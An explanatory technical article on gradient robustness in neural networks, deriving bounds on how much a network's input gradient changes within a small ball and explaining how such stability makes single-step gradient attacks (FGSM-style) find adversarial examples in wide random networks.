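# Gradient robustness in neural networks: how much the input gradient changes in a small ball, and why it matters

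## What it means for a network's gradient to be stable

A neural network has gradient robustness, or gradient stability, at a given input if its input gradient changes little anywhere in a small ball around that input. The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Many attacks on image classifiers, some proofs that no attack can succeed, and several ways of explaining a prediction compute this gradient at one point and rely on it at nearby points. How reliable this is depends on how much the gradient changes between those points.

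### Networks, gradients and attacks

Here, a network is a function f that turns a list of d numbers x, such as the pixel values of a picture, into a single number. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to every entry of the result. In the notation of *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025), a single entry, or neuron, computes σ(w·x + b), where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. A very common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero; smoother variants round off the corner. The network's gradient changes from one input to another only because σ is nonlinear. If σ were a straight line, the layers would collapse into one linear map, and the gradient would be the same at every input.

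The gradient here is taken with respect to the input, which varies while the weights stay fixed. Training instead adjusts the weights, using the gradient with respect to them on fixed data.

With two classes, the sign of f(x) determines the predicted class. With more classes, f can be the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, and is negative when another class scores higher. In both cases, the flip distance of a correctly classified input with f(x) > 0 is how far the input has to move before f reaches zero.

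A short flip distance makes adversarial examples possible. Petersen and Zech call x′ an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance δ of x and belongs to the same true class, but the network classifies x correctly and x′ wrongly. In their example, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a wombat after almost invisible noise is added. The true class must stay the same because if the change really turned the picture into one of a wombat, the network's new label would be correct. Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in 2013.

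To find such inputs, an attacker usually follows the gradient of the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack that computes the gradient once, at x, and shifts every coordinate by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a multi-step attack that recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps and moves back into the permitted ball whenever a step has left it. FGSM therefore depends more than PGD on the gradient at x still being roughly right at distance ε.

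Adversarial training is the standard defence. At each step of training, an attack perturbs the training inputs to raise the loss, and the network then trains on the perturbed inputs. The result is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. This is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against all perturbations of that size, because a better attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) point out in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that adversarial training aims to make the function's values stable, and that any benefit to the stability of the gradient is indirect.

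The gradient of the loss and the gradient of the score f can behave quite differently. For the common logistic loss log(1 + e^(−f)), the loss gradient is −∇f/(1 + e^f). It lies along the same line as ∇f, but at f = 20 it is only about two billionths as long. If f is linear, ∇f is the same everywhere, while the length of the loss gradient varies with the input. Stability therefore has to be defined for a particular function, which in what follows is the score f.

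### Measuring the change

Fix an input x and a radius r. The gradient change over the ball of radius r around x is

ω(r) = sup ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Because ω(r) is a supremum, it measures the worst case in the ball. A gradient that is nearly constant at almost every point but points in a very different direction in one small region counts as unstable, which is the right convention when an attacker may search for that region. The value of ω(r) never decreases as r grows, and it is zero exactly when f is affine throughout the ball.

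Some proofs compare the gradients at two arbitrary points of the ball, rather than at one point and the centre. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) does both at different stages of one argument. The resulting bounds differ by at most a factor of two, because every gradient in the ball is within ω(r) of the gradient at the centre, so any two are within 2ω(r) of each other.

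Distances here are Euclidean unless stated otherwise. If an attacker is instead limited in how much each pixel can change, the size of a step is its largest coordinate in absolute value, and the matching length for a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The value of ω(r) is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the scale of f. Multiplying f by ten makes both the gradient and its change ten times larger without changing any decision. It is more useful to compare ω(r) with the length of the gradient at x, or with f(x)/r, the average slope that would bring the score to zero at distance r. Daniely and Mehalel, for instance, require the change to be at most a third of a lower bound on the gradient's length.

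Two constants appear throughout this subject, and they are easy to confuse because both carry the name of Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constant of f, written L, is the smallest number for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖

holds for all pairs of points. It caps the length of the gradient. The curvature constant β is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, the smallest number for which

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ β‖x′ − x‖

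holds for all pairs. It caps the speed at which the gradient changes, so ω(r) ≤ βr. Where f has second derivatives, β is the largest spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) that the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, reaches anywhere.

Neither constant determines the other. The function f(x) = 1000x has L = 1000 and β = 0, while f(x) = 1 + 0.001·cos(1000x) has L = 1 and β = 1000. A bound on L does imply ω(r) ≤ 2L, because two vectors of length at most L differ by at most 2L. This bound is weak because it doesn't tighten as the ball shrinks, and it allows the gradient to reverse completely.

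### The error of the straight-line prediction

Knowing f and its gradient at x, one can predict the score after a step u by extending the tangent: f(x) + ∇f(x)·u. Gradient stability controls how wrong this prediction can be. The derivation takes three lines. Walk from x to x + u in a straight line and add up the slopes on the way:

f(x + u) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tu)·u dt.

Subtract the predicted change ∇f(x)·u from both sides, which puts it under the integral as well:

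f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u = ∫₀¹ [∇f(x + tu) − ∇f(x)]·u dt.

The bracket is a difference of gradients at two points no more than t‖u‖ apart, so its length is at most ω(t‖u‖), and its product with u is at most ‖u‖·ω(t‖u‖). As ω never decreases, replacing t by 1 gives

|f(x + u) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·u| ≤ ‖u‖·ω(‖u‖).

If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant β, then ω(t‖u‖) is at most βt‖u‖. Integrating t from 0 to 1 gives a factor of 1/2, which improves the bound to β‖u‖²/2.

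Petersen and Zech prove that a function satisfies the quadratic bound with constant β at every pair of points if and only if its gradient is Lipschitz with constant β. They state this for a training loss as a function of the weights, and write L for β, but the proof works for any differentiable function of several variables, including a differentiable score as a function of the input.

### Three examples

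A function can have a perfectly stable gradient and still change sign close to an input. Let f(x) = w·x, where w is a unit vector in a random direction in d = 10,000 dimensions, and let ‖x‖ = 100, so that a typical coordinate of x has size 1. The gradient is w at every input, so ω(r) = 0 for every r. The score w·x has a typical size of ‖x‖/√d = 1. If it is positive, a step of length s against w lowers it by s, so a step of about 1, a hundredth of the length of x, flips the sign. A step of the same length in a random direction would change the score by only about 0.01.

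The change needed per pixel is even smaller. The absolute values of the entries of w sum to about 80, so shifting every coordinate by about 0.0125 in the worst direction is enough to flip the classification. Petersen and Zech use such linear classifiers to show that high dimension alone is a potential cause of adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel use them as a benchmark for attacks on deep networks. Flipping a random linear function takes a step of order ‖x‖/√d, so an attack on a deep network that needs no larger step is essentially as good as one can hope for.

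Let x be a single number and f(x) = 1 − 50x², starting from x = 0. The gradient there is zero, so the linear approximation stays at 1 for every x. But the score reaches zero, where the classification flips, at x = 1/√50, about 0.141. The gradient at x is −100x, which gives β = 100 and ω(r) = 100r. The error of the linear approximation is 50x², which equals the inequality's upper bound, βx²/2, so the quadratic bound cannot be improved in general. FGSM started at 0 would not move, since the sign of zero is zero, but PGD started slightly to one side would easily find the flip.

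Let f(x) = 1 − 0.1x, again starting from x = 0. The score starts at 1, as in the parabola, and the gradient is constant, as in the random linear function, but its length is only 0.1. Because the gradient is small and stable, the sign doesn't flip until x = 10.

| Function | Score at start | Gradient length | Gradient change ω(r) | Predicted flip distance | True flip distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
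| w·x, random w, d = 10,000 | about 1 | 1 | 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 − 50x² | 1 | 0 | 100r | none | 0.141 |
| 1 − 0.1x | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Both w·x and 1 − 0.1x have constant gradients, so they are equally stable, even though one flips ten times sooner than the other. Judged by gradient size alone, the parabola looks the safest of the three, but it is the most fragile. The ripple 1 + 0.001·cos(1000x) looks fragile by the same measure but is safe. At x = π/2000, its score is 1 and its slope is −1, so the tangent predicts a flip at distance 1, but the score never falls below 0.999.

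Size and stability are informative only together, and the straight-line inequality shows how they combine. Write g for the length of the gradient at x, and suppose f(x) > 0. No step of length r or less can lower the score by more than r·(g + ω(r)), and a step of length r straight against the gradient lowers it by at least r·(g − ω(r)). It follows that

- if r·(g + ω(r)) < f(x), the sign does not change anywhere in the ball;
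- if r·(g − ω(r)) > f(x), the sign does change somewhere in the ball.

We can therefore use the same bound on ω(r) to prove safety when g is small and vulnerability when g is large. For a linear function, ω(r) is zero, so the safety condition stops holding and the flip condition starts holding at the same distance, f(x)/g. For the parabola, the safety condition holds up to r = 0.1, or 0.141 with the sharper quadratic bound. The flip condition never holds, because the gradient change exceeds the gradient as soon as r is above zero. At distances where neither condition holds, we cannot determine from the gradient at x whether a flip is possible. This range of distances widens as ω(r) grows.

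In 2019, Lee and colleagues distinguished gradient stability from the absence of adversarial examples. They wrote that "a stable gradient can be large or small", provided it stays roughly the same within a local region. They added that a large gradient, stable or not, is likely to help in finding an adversarial example. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the ripple is an exception because its slope of 1 reverses within about 0.003, far too soon for the score to reach zero.

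### The name and its rivals

The term "gradient robustness" is recent and not yet settled. Daniely and Mehalel use it as a section title in a February 2026 paper. In that section, they bound how much the gradient of a convolutional network with random weights changes, as a step towards proving that a single gradient step flips such a network's decision. Older work on the same property, or on close relatives of it, uses several other names.

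*Smoothness* is the term from optimisation. Petersen and Zech call a function L-smooth when its gradient has Lipschitz constant L (written β here). Elsewhere in mathematics, "smooth" often means only that a function has derivatives of every order, however large, and the ripple is smooth in that sense. *Low curvature* refers to a small input Hessian, sometimes at x alone and sometimes throughout a ball. Only a bound that holds throughout the ball limits ω(r), because the Hessian at x does not constrain the Hessian at nearby points.

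Lee and colleagues use the term *stable derivatives* in their work on networks with ReLU and other piecewise linear activations. They compute a ball in which the gradient is exactly constant. Such a network usually has no finite β, because its gradient jumps at the border between two linear pieces. But at an input inside one piece, ω(r) is zero until the ball reaches the border.

*Local linearity* usually refers to how far the values of f deviate from its linear approximation within the ball. A stable gradient guarantees a small deviation, by the inequality above, but the deviation can also be small when the gradient is unstable. For example, the ripple's tangent at x = 0 is flat, and the ripple stays within 0.002 of it everywhere, even though its slope swings between −1 and 1 hundreds of times per unit of length.

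## Bounding the change in the gradient layer by layer

If the activation is smooth, we can bound the gradient change ω(r) from the sizes of the weights and two numbers that describe the activation, without computing the gradient throughout the ball.

### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, f(x) = u·σ(Wx). Row i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, holds the input weights of neuron i, and uᵢ is the weight on its output. The entries of Wx are the pre-activations, the numbers that enter the activation. Offsets would change nothing below, because they shift the pre-activations at x and at x′ equally. By the chain rule,

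∇f(x) = Wᵀ diag(σ′(Wx)) u,

where diag(v) is the matrix with the entries of v on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In other words, the gradient is the sum of the vectors uᵢ σ′(wᵢ·x) wᵢ. Each neuron contributes its own weight vector, scaled by its output weight and by the slope of the activation at its current pre-activation. The weights are the same at every input, so only the slopes change as x moves:

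∇f(x′) − ∇f(x) = Wᵀ [u ⊙ (σ′(Wx′) − σ′(Wx))],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Three facts bound the length of the right-hand side:

- Multiplying by Wᵀ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most ‖W‖, the spectral norm of W.
- Multiplying entry by entry with u lengthens a vector by a factor of at most max|uᵢ|.
- Each slope changes by at most max|σ″| times the change in its pre-activation, so the vector of slope changes has length at most max|σ″|·‖W(x′ − x)‖, which is at most max|σ″|·‖W‖·‖x′ − x‖.

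Multiplying the three factors gives

β ≤ ‖W‖² · max|uᵢ| · max|σ″|.

The norm of W appears squared because W is applied twice. W maps a change in the input to a change in the pre-activations, and its transpose maps the resulting change in the slopes to a change in the gradient.

*A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020) proves in one line the corresponding bound on the Lipschitz constant of f, L ≤ max|σ′|·‖W‖·‖u‖. This bound depends on the length of u, whereas the curvature bound depends on u only through its largest entry. If u has length 1 and its weight is spread equally over m neurons, every entry has size 1/√m, so with ‖W‖ fixed, the curvature bound falls as m grows while the Lipschitz bound stays the same. If all the weight is on one neuron, then f(x) = σ(w·x) and β = ‖w‖²·max|σ″|, regardless of how many other neurons the network has.

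Other groupings of the same factors give other valid bounds. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) first bounds the largest change in any single slope, rather than the length of the whole vector of changes. For the network above, this gives max|σ″|·‖u‖·‖W‖·max‖wᵢ‖, which can be smaller than the bound with max|uᵢ| when u is concentrated on a few neurons but is much larger when u is spread out. The paper then proves a sharper version, here max|σ″|·‖Wᵀdiag(u)‖·‖W‖, which is never larger than the bound with max|uᵢ|.

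One can also start from second derivatives. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, write the input Hessian of this network as Wᵀ diag(u ⊙ σ″(Wx)) W and note that only σ″(Wx) depends on x. They therefore set each neuron's σ″ to whichever of its two extreme values makes the Hessian's eigenvalues as large, or as small, as possible. For an activation such as tanh, whose σ″ ranges symmetrically between −C and C, the result is

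β ≤ C·‖Wᵀ diag(|u|) W‖,

where |u| is the vector of absolute values of u. This is again at most ‖W‖²·max|uᵢ|·C, and often well below it.

### What the activation contributes

The one-layer bound depends on the activation only through max|σ″|. In deeper networks, max|σ′| matters too, because the activation's slope affects how much of a change each layer passes to the next. Singla and Feizi derive both maxima for sigmoid, tanh and ordinary softplus (α = 1 below). The other values come from differentiating the formulas.

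| Activation | σ(z) | Largest σ′ | Largest absolute value of σ″ | Where σ″ is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.25 | 0.096 | z = ±1.32 |
| tanh | tanh(z) | 1 | 0.77 | z = ±0.66 |
| SiLU | z·sigmoid(z) | 1.10 | 0.5 | z = 0 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | 1.13 | 0.80 | z = 0 |
| Softplus, sharpness α | log(1 + e^(αz))/α | 1 (approached for large z) | α/4 | z = 0 |
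| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 | no finite value | slope jumps at z = 0 |

As α grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the maximum of σ″ grows without limit. The argument therefore gives no finite bound for ReLU networks, which need a different treatment.

A small σ″ in the table doesn't by itself make an activation more stable. Sigmoid's value is an eighth of tanh's, but tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1, so any tanh network with one hidden layer is also a sigmoid network with W and u doubled and a constant added. Doubling W multiplies the bound by four and doubling u multiplies it by two, which cancels the factor of eight, so the bound is the same for both descriptions of the function.

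The derivation only needs a cap on how fast σ′ changes, so σ″ doesn't have to exist everywhere. Entesari and colleagues point this out with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which in its usual form equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope rises smoothly to 1 and then stays there, so σ″ jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0. But σ′ never changes at a rate above 1, so 1 can replace max|σ″| in the bound.

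### A calculated example

This calculation uses a tanh network with random weights, where the input dimension d and the width m are both 10,000. The entries of W are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, and the entries of u have variance 1/m. The input's coordinates have typical size 1, so ‖x‖ is about 100 and each pre-activation has variance 1.

For a large square matrix of this kind, random matrix theory puts ‖W‖ at about 2. The entries of u have standard deviation 0.01, and the largest of 10,000 such numbers typically lies about four standard deviations from zero, so max|uᵢ| is about 0.04. The table gives 0.77 for tanh. Hence

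β ≤ 2² × 0.04 × 0.77 ≈ 0.12.

Because the weights are random, the squared length of the gradient is close to the sum of uᵢ²σ′(wᵢ·x)². That sum is close to the average of σ′(Z)² for a standard normal Z, which is 0.464, so the gradient has a length of about 0.68. Within a distance of 1 from x, the gradient can change by at most 0.12, less than a fifth of its length.

The bound on β would be useless for a much smaller network. With d = m = 100, the largest output weight is about 0.27 and the bound is about 0.8, more than the length of the gradient. With d = m = 1,000,000, the bound is about 0.015. The gradient's length stays near 0.68 and the Lipschitz bound near 2 across these sizes.

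### More hidden layers

In a network with t hidden layers, the slopes in one layer affect how the gradient passes through all the others. Daniely and Mehalel handle this with a recursion that starts at the output. They state it for convolutional networks, but it works for any stack of layers.

Let h₀ = x, and for each layer ℓ = 1, …, t let z_ℓ = W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1) be the pre-activations and h_ℓ = σ(z_ℓ) the outputs. The network's score is f(x) = u·h_t. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, begins with p_(t+1) = u and works back towards the input through

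p_ℓ = W_ℓᵀ D_ℓ p_(ℓ+1), with D_ℓ = diag(σ′(z_ℓ)).

Each p_ℓ is the gradient of the score with respect to h_(ℓ−1), so p₁ is the input gradient. Now compute the same quantities at a second input x′ in the ball, and mark them with a prime. Adding and subtracting W_ℓᵀ D′_ℓ p_(ℓ+1) splits the change into two parts:

p′_ℓ − p_ℓ = W_ℓᵀ D′_ℓ (p′_(ℓ+1) − p_(ℓ+1)) + W_ℓᵀ (D′_ℓ − D_ℓ) p_(ℓ+1).

The first part passes on the change that has built up between the output and layer ℓ. The second part is new change from the slopes of layer ℓ. It has the same form as in the one-layer network, with p_(ℓ+1) in place of u.

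Three quantities are enough to bound both parts:

- P is the largest absolute value of any entry of the backpropagated gradients p₂, …, p_(t+1) at x.
- S is the largest spectral norm of any layer.
- M is the largest length, over all layers and all x′ in the ball, of the change in a layer's vector of activation derivatives, σ′(z′_ℓ) − σ′(z_ℓ).

Write e_ℓ for the length of p′_ℓ − p_ℓ, and let a = max|σ′|·S, the most that one layer and its activation can stretch a vector. Then e_ℓ ≤ a·e_(ℓ+1) + S·P·M. At the output, e_(t+1) is zero, because u doesn't depend on the input. Applying the inequality t times gives

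ω(r) ≤ S·P·M·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)).

For t = 1 the sum in brackets is 1, and we recover the one-layer bound.

Daniely and Mehalel replace the sum with the simpler but larger (a + 2)^(t+1). This doesn't matter for a theorem about very wide networks of fixed depth, but it makes the published formula poor for estimating actual values. In the tanh example, where a is 2, the replacement increases the factor from 1 to 16 and the bound from 0.12 to about 2. Their definition of P also mistakenly omits u, which the first step of the recursion uses. The result still holds because the entries of u satisfy the same bound as the rest.

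### Why width helps

If the weights are random, as at the start of training, and a is at least 1, then P is the only one of the three quantities that depends strongly on the width.

M is max|σ″| times the distance that the pre-activations move. Moving the input by r moves the pre-activations of layer ℓ by at most S·a^(ℓ−1)·r, because each layer stretches the movement by a factor of at most S and each activation by a factor of at most max|σ′|. So M ≤ max|σ″|·S·a^(t−1)·r, which does not explicitly depend on the number of neurons.

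For fully connected random layers, S stays bounded as the width grows. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) proves this for each layer's stretching factor, although the paper is mainly about how a network's output depends on its weights. Convolutional layers are harder to bound because they reuse a small set of weights at every position of the picture. The layer's full matrix is huge but contains few independent random numbers, so the standard theorems don't apply directly. Daniely and Mehalel get around this by splitting the input into Fourier components, which the layer processes separately. Each component lies in a space of dimension at most twice the number of input channels (values per position), whatever the size of the picture. They bound the spectral norm on each component and combine the bounds. With probability at least 99%, the layer's spectral norm is at most 30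 if the layer has enough channels compared with the logarithm of the number of positions and the number of channels falls sufficiently from input to output. The upper bound alone holds under weaker conditions.

P shrinks because the output weights are small and random. At a fixed input x, every entry of p_ℓ is a weighted sum of the entries of u, and the weights in that sum depend only on the hidden layers. Given the hidden layers, the entry is therefore a normal random number with mean zero. Its standard deviation is at most a^t/√m, where m is now the size of the last hidden layer. The largest of many normal numbers is only slightly larger than a typical one, and Daniely and Mehalel obtain

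P ≤ √(2 log(200·t·n)) · a^t/√m

with probability at least 99%, where n is the size of the largest layer. The logarithm grows so slowly that the square root of m wins.

This argument works only because x was chosen without looking at u. An attacker picks x′ after seeing all the weights, so the entries of the backpropagated gradient at x′ need not behave like random numbers. The recursion avoids this problem because it uses P only at x and counts any difference at x′ as part of e_(ℓ+1).

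So for a fixed depth and radius, ω(r) tends to zero as the layers widen, but the length of the gradient does not. In a very wide random network, the gradient is therefore nearly constant across the ball, as the one-step attack of Daniely and Mehalel requires. But the ball's radius stays fixed while the length of a typical input grows like √d, so the gradients at two unrelated inputs can still differ considerably.

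### Why depth hurts

The multi-layer bound contains a factor of a^t from the bound on P, a^(t−1) from the bound on M, and another power of a, with exponent about t − 1, from the sum, so it grows roughly like a^(3t). With a = 2, as for the random tanh layers above, one more layer multiplies the bound by about 8. Since the bound falls only with the square root of the width, the network would have to be about 64 times wider to offset that increase.

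Even if P stays at 0.04 at every depth, the bound soon exceeds the gradient's length. For tanh layers of width 10,000 and a radius of 1, the bound is 0.12 with one hidden layer, 0.74 with two, 3.4 with three and 61 with five. With two hidden layers, the gradient's length is only about 0.54, so a change within the bound could already reverse the gradient.

The usual bound on the Lipschitz constant has the same weakness. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states that if a network's activations have slope at most 1, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. This product grows exponentially with depth when the norms exceed 1 by a fixed amount.

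It is the stretching that causes this growth, and depth without stretching is much less of a problem. Entesari and colleagues show this with a rule for two functions applied in turn. If h(x) = F(G(x)), then

β_h ≤ L_F·β_G + β_F·L_G².

The bound on the curvature of a composition adds two terms. The first is the inner function's curvature multiplied by the slope of the outer function F, and the second is F's curvature multiplied by the square of the inner function's slope. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, both slope factors are at most 1, and the bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' own curvature constants, which grows in proportion to the depth. Random layers don't satisfy this condition, but a designer can build layers that do.

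### Where the bound is loose

The multi-layer bound assumes the worst case at every layer. A random square layer with spectral norm 2 doubles the length of a vector only in special directions, and leaves the length of a typical vector almost unchanged. For a movement to double at every layer, each layer would have to send it into the direction that the next layer stretches most. The layers of a random network are not aligned in this way, and the tanh slopes, which are mostly below 1, also shrink the movement.

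The bound is loose even with one hidden layer. In the tanh example it gives 0.12, while the sharper formula of Singla and Feizi gives about 0.04. The smaller figure is the true β here because the matrix W is square and almost certainly invertible, so some input puts every neuron at whichever pre-activation, 0.66 or −0.66, makes its σ″ term contribute most to the change in the gradient. But that input typically has a length in the thousands, whereas the inputs of interest have length 100.

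Near an ordinary input, a small step in a random direction changes the gradient by about 0.0055 per unit of distance, roughly a twentieth of what the bound allows. The gap is wider over long distances. Two unrelated inputs of length 100 are about 141 apart, and at that distance the bound allows a change of 17, but the calculated change is about 0.44 because the slopes of tanh stay between 0 and 1. These figures describe typical behaviour and can't replace the worst-case bound in a proof, because an attacker doesn't choose directions at random.

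Some bounds also don't account for the cancellation between positive and negative weights. Singla and Feizi's bound for deep networks needs a limit on the backpropagated gradient that holds at every input, which they get by replacing all weights with their absolute values. For a random tanh network with two hidden layers of width 10,000, this gives a limit of about 0.64 for the entries of the gradient with respect to the first layer's outputs. At a given input, the largest of those entries is only about 0.03, because the terms in each sum have random signs and mostly cancel. The limit also stays the same as the network widens, so it doesn't reflect the effect that makes wide random networks stable. But it holds for any weights, including trained ones, and can be computed from the weight matrices.

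Singla and Feizi measured the effect of depth in trained networks too. They trained sigmoid networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared their upper bound on the curvature with the largest curvature found at the test images. The gap widened quickly with depth. The average radius they could prove free of adversarial examples fell from 0.485 with one hidden layer to 0.069 with two and 0.0045 with three. CROWN, a method that bounds the network's output without using curvature, gave average radii of 0.284, 0.246 and 0.195 for the same networks. Most of the hundredfold fall therefore came from the curvature bound rather than from the networks becoming more fragile. This is why certifying a trained network usually requires tighter bounds or training that keeps the curvature small.

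## Proving that a stable gradient puts an adversarial example nearby

In a wide random network of fixed depth, the gradient barely changes within a ball around the input. If the gradient is also large enough to bring the output to zero inside that ball, one step against the gradient within the ball flips the output's sign. Several proofs that random networks have adversarial examples use this argument. They count any small input change that flips the sign as adversarial, because a random network has learned no task and there is no true class to preserve.

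### Three checks and one step

Daniely and Mehalel base their proof on three checks. For a network f, an input x and two positive numbers a and C, they require

- a small output: |f(x)| ≤ a;
- a large gradient: ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C;
- a stable gradient: ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ C/3 for every x′ within distance 2a/C of x.

Suppose that f(x) is positive. (If it is negative, the same argument applies to −f.) As before, let g be the length of ∇f(x). The attack takes a single step against the gradient:

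u = −(2a/g²)·∇f(x).

This step has length 2a/g, which is at most 2a/C, so every point between x and x + u lies in the ball where the gradient is stable. The straight-line inequality then gives

f(x + u) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x)·u + ‖u‖·C/3.

Each term on the right has a simple bound:

- f(x) ≤ a, because the output is small.
- ∇f(x)·u = −(2a/g²)·g² = −2a, by the choice of the step.
- ‖u‖·C/3 = (2a/g)·(C/3) ≤ 2a/3, because C ≤ g.

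Therefore

f(x + u) ≤ a − 2a + 2a/3 = −a/3.

The step takes the output from at most a to at most −a/3, which flips its sign.

The fraction of one third can be replaced by any θ below 1/2. If the gradient changes by at most θC in the ball, the same step takes the output to at most a − 2a(1 − θ), which is then negative. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a version without a or C. If the tangent predicts that a gradient step will change the output by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the relative change in the gradient. This relative change is the gradient's largest change within reach of the step, divided by the gradient's length at x.

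An attacker could also follow gradient flow, an idealised attack that moves continuously in the direction of the current gradient. Under the same three checks, the gradient's length stays above C − C/3 = 2C/3 throughout the ball, so a path of length 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, again enough to flip the sign. This version only needs the gradient to stay long, because the path turns whenever the gradient does.

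### Finishing the tanh example

The tanh network from the previous section has 10,000 inputs, 10,000 hidden neurons and an input of length 100. Its gradient has a length of about 0.68, so we only still need the size of the output. For a fixed hidden layer, the output is normally distributed with mean zero, and its variance is the average of tanh² over the pre-activations. For standard normal pre-activations this average is 0.394, so a typical output has size √0.394, or about 0.63.

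For an output of 0.63, the tangent reaches zero after a step of 0.63/0.68, or about 0.93. The gradient can change by at most 0.12 per unit of distance, so after a step of length s the tangent's error is at most 0.06s². The sign has certainly flipped once 0.68s − 0.06s² exceeds 0.63, which happens at a step of about 1.0, or 1% of ‖x‖. This step changes a typical coordinate by about 0.01, while the coordinates have a typical size of 1. A step of the same length in a random direction would change the output by only about 0.007.

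With a = 0.63 and C = 0.68, the three checks are stricter than this calculation. They allow the gradient to change by at most 0.23 within a radius of 1.85. The bound of 0.12 per unit of distance gives a change almost exactly at that limit. The network's true curvature constant, about 0.04, gives a change of 0.07, which is well within it.

Some random draws give outputs larger than 0.63, but 95% of all draws give outputs below 1.23. With the curvature constant of 0.04, a step of about 1.9 flips the sign of the output in all of that 95%.

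### Why the distance can't be much smaller

In this example, ‖x‖/√d is 1, and the flip happens at about that distance. The flip distance is rarely much shorter for a random linear function w·x. It equals ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and x, and the squared cosine averages 1/d. The distance is less than a tenth of ‖x‖/√d in only about 8% of draws. A network whose activation is σ(z) = z computes a linear function, so a theorem giving much shorter distances for all random networks would be false.

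The tanh network's Lipschitz constant also gives a lower limit on the distance. The constant is at most about 2, so the input must move more than 0.31 to bring an output of 0.63 to zero.

The distance usually can't be much larger either, at least for functions that take both signs on a fair share of inputs. On a sphere in many dimensions, any region that covers half the surface comes within a few multiples of ‖x‖/√d of almost every point. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, by which a spherical cap has the least area within a given distance of it among all regions of its size. So for any such function, a randomly chosen input almost always has a point of the opposite sign nearby. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that this explains why adversarial examples are so common, but not why a simple gradient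 attack finds them. A stable gradient also explains why the attack succeeds.

### Fully connected networks

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which introduced FGSM, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. The theorems on random networks can be read as proofs of this idea for untrained weights.

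In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first such result for Euclidean distance. It covers fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, gradient flow flips the output's sign within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, with probability tending to 1 as the dimension d grows. The proof shows that the gradient's norm stays large throughout a ball, but not that the gradient keeps its direction. This is enough for gradient flow, but a single long step could continue in a direction that no longer lowers the output. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result also holds for networks whose layers don't shrink and for convolutional networks.

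For networks with one hidden layer ("two-layer" networks in their title), Bubeck and colleagues dropped the requirement that layers shrink and replaced gradient flow with a single gradient step. For smooth activations such as tanh, they require σ to be non-constant and both σ and σ′ to be Lipschitz. The number of neurons can be far larger than d but must grow subexponentially in d. A step no longer than a constant times √log(1/γ) is enough to keep the attack's failure probability at most γ.

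The bound from the spectral norms is too weak to prove this. With m hidden neurons, ‖W‖ is about 1 + √(m/d), so when m is much larger than d, the product ‖W‖²·max|uᵢ| grows roughly like √m/d. The bound becomes useless when m reaches about d². Bubeck and colleagues instead use the randomness of the output weights a second time. They fix a displacement δ and a direction v, and write the change in the gradient along v as a sum over neurons. The output weights have random signs, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum is of order ‖δ‖/d, regardless of the number of neurons.

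An attacker can choose any displacement after seeing the weights, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. The proof applies the estimate to a fine grid of displacements and directions. The grid has exponentially many points, which costs a factor of about √d, and the gradient change comes out at no more than a constant times

‖δ‖·(√(log m/d) + 1/√m).

More neurons require a finer grid, which introduces the log m and is why the width must be subexponential. The gradient is therefore nearly constant over distances much shorter than √d, the length of the input, and the flip needs a distance of only about 1.

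The constants in the published inequality make its bound loose. For the tanh example and a failure probability of 5%, the inequality allows the gradient to change by about 1.0 per unit of distance, whereas the spectral norms give a bound of 0.12. Because the gradient's length is 0.68, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a network of that size, even though its conclusion is true there.

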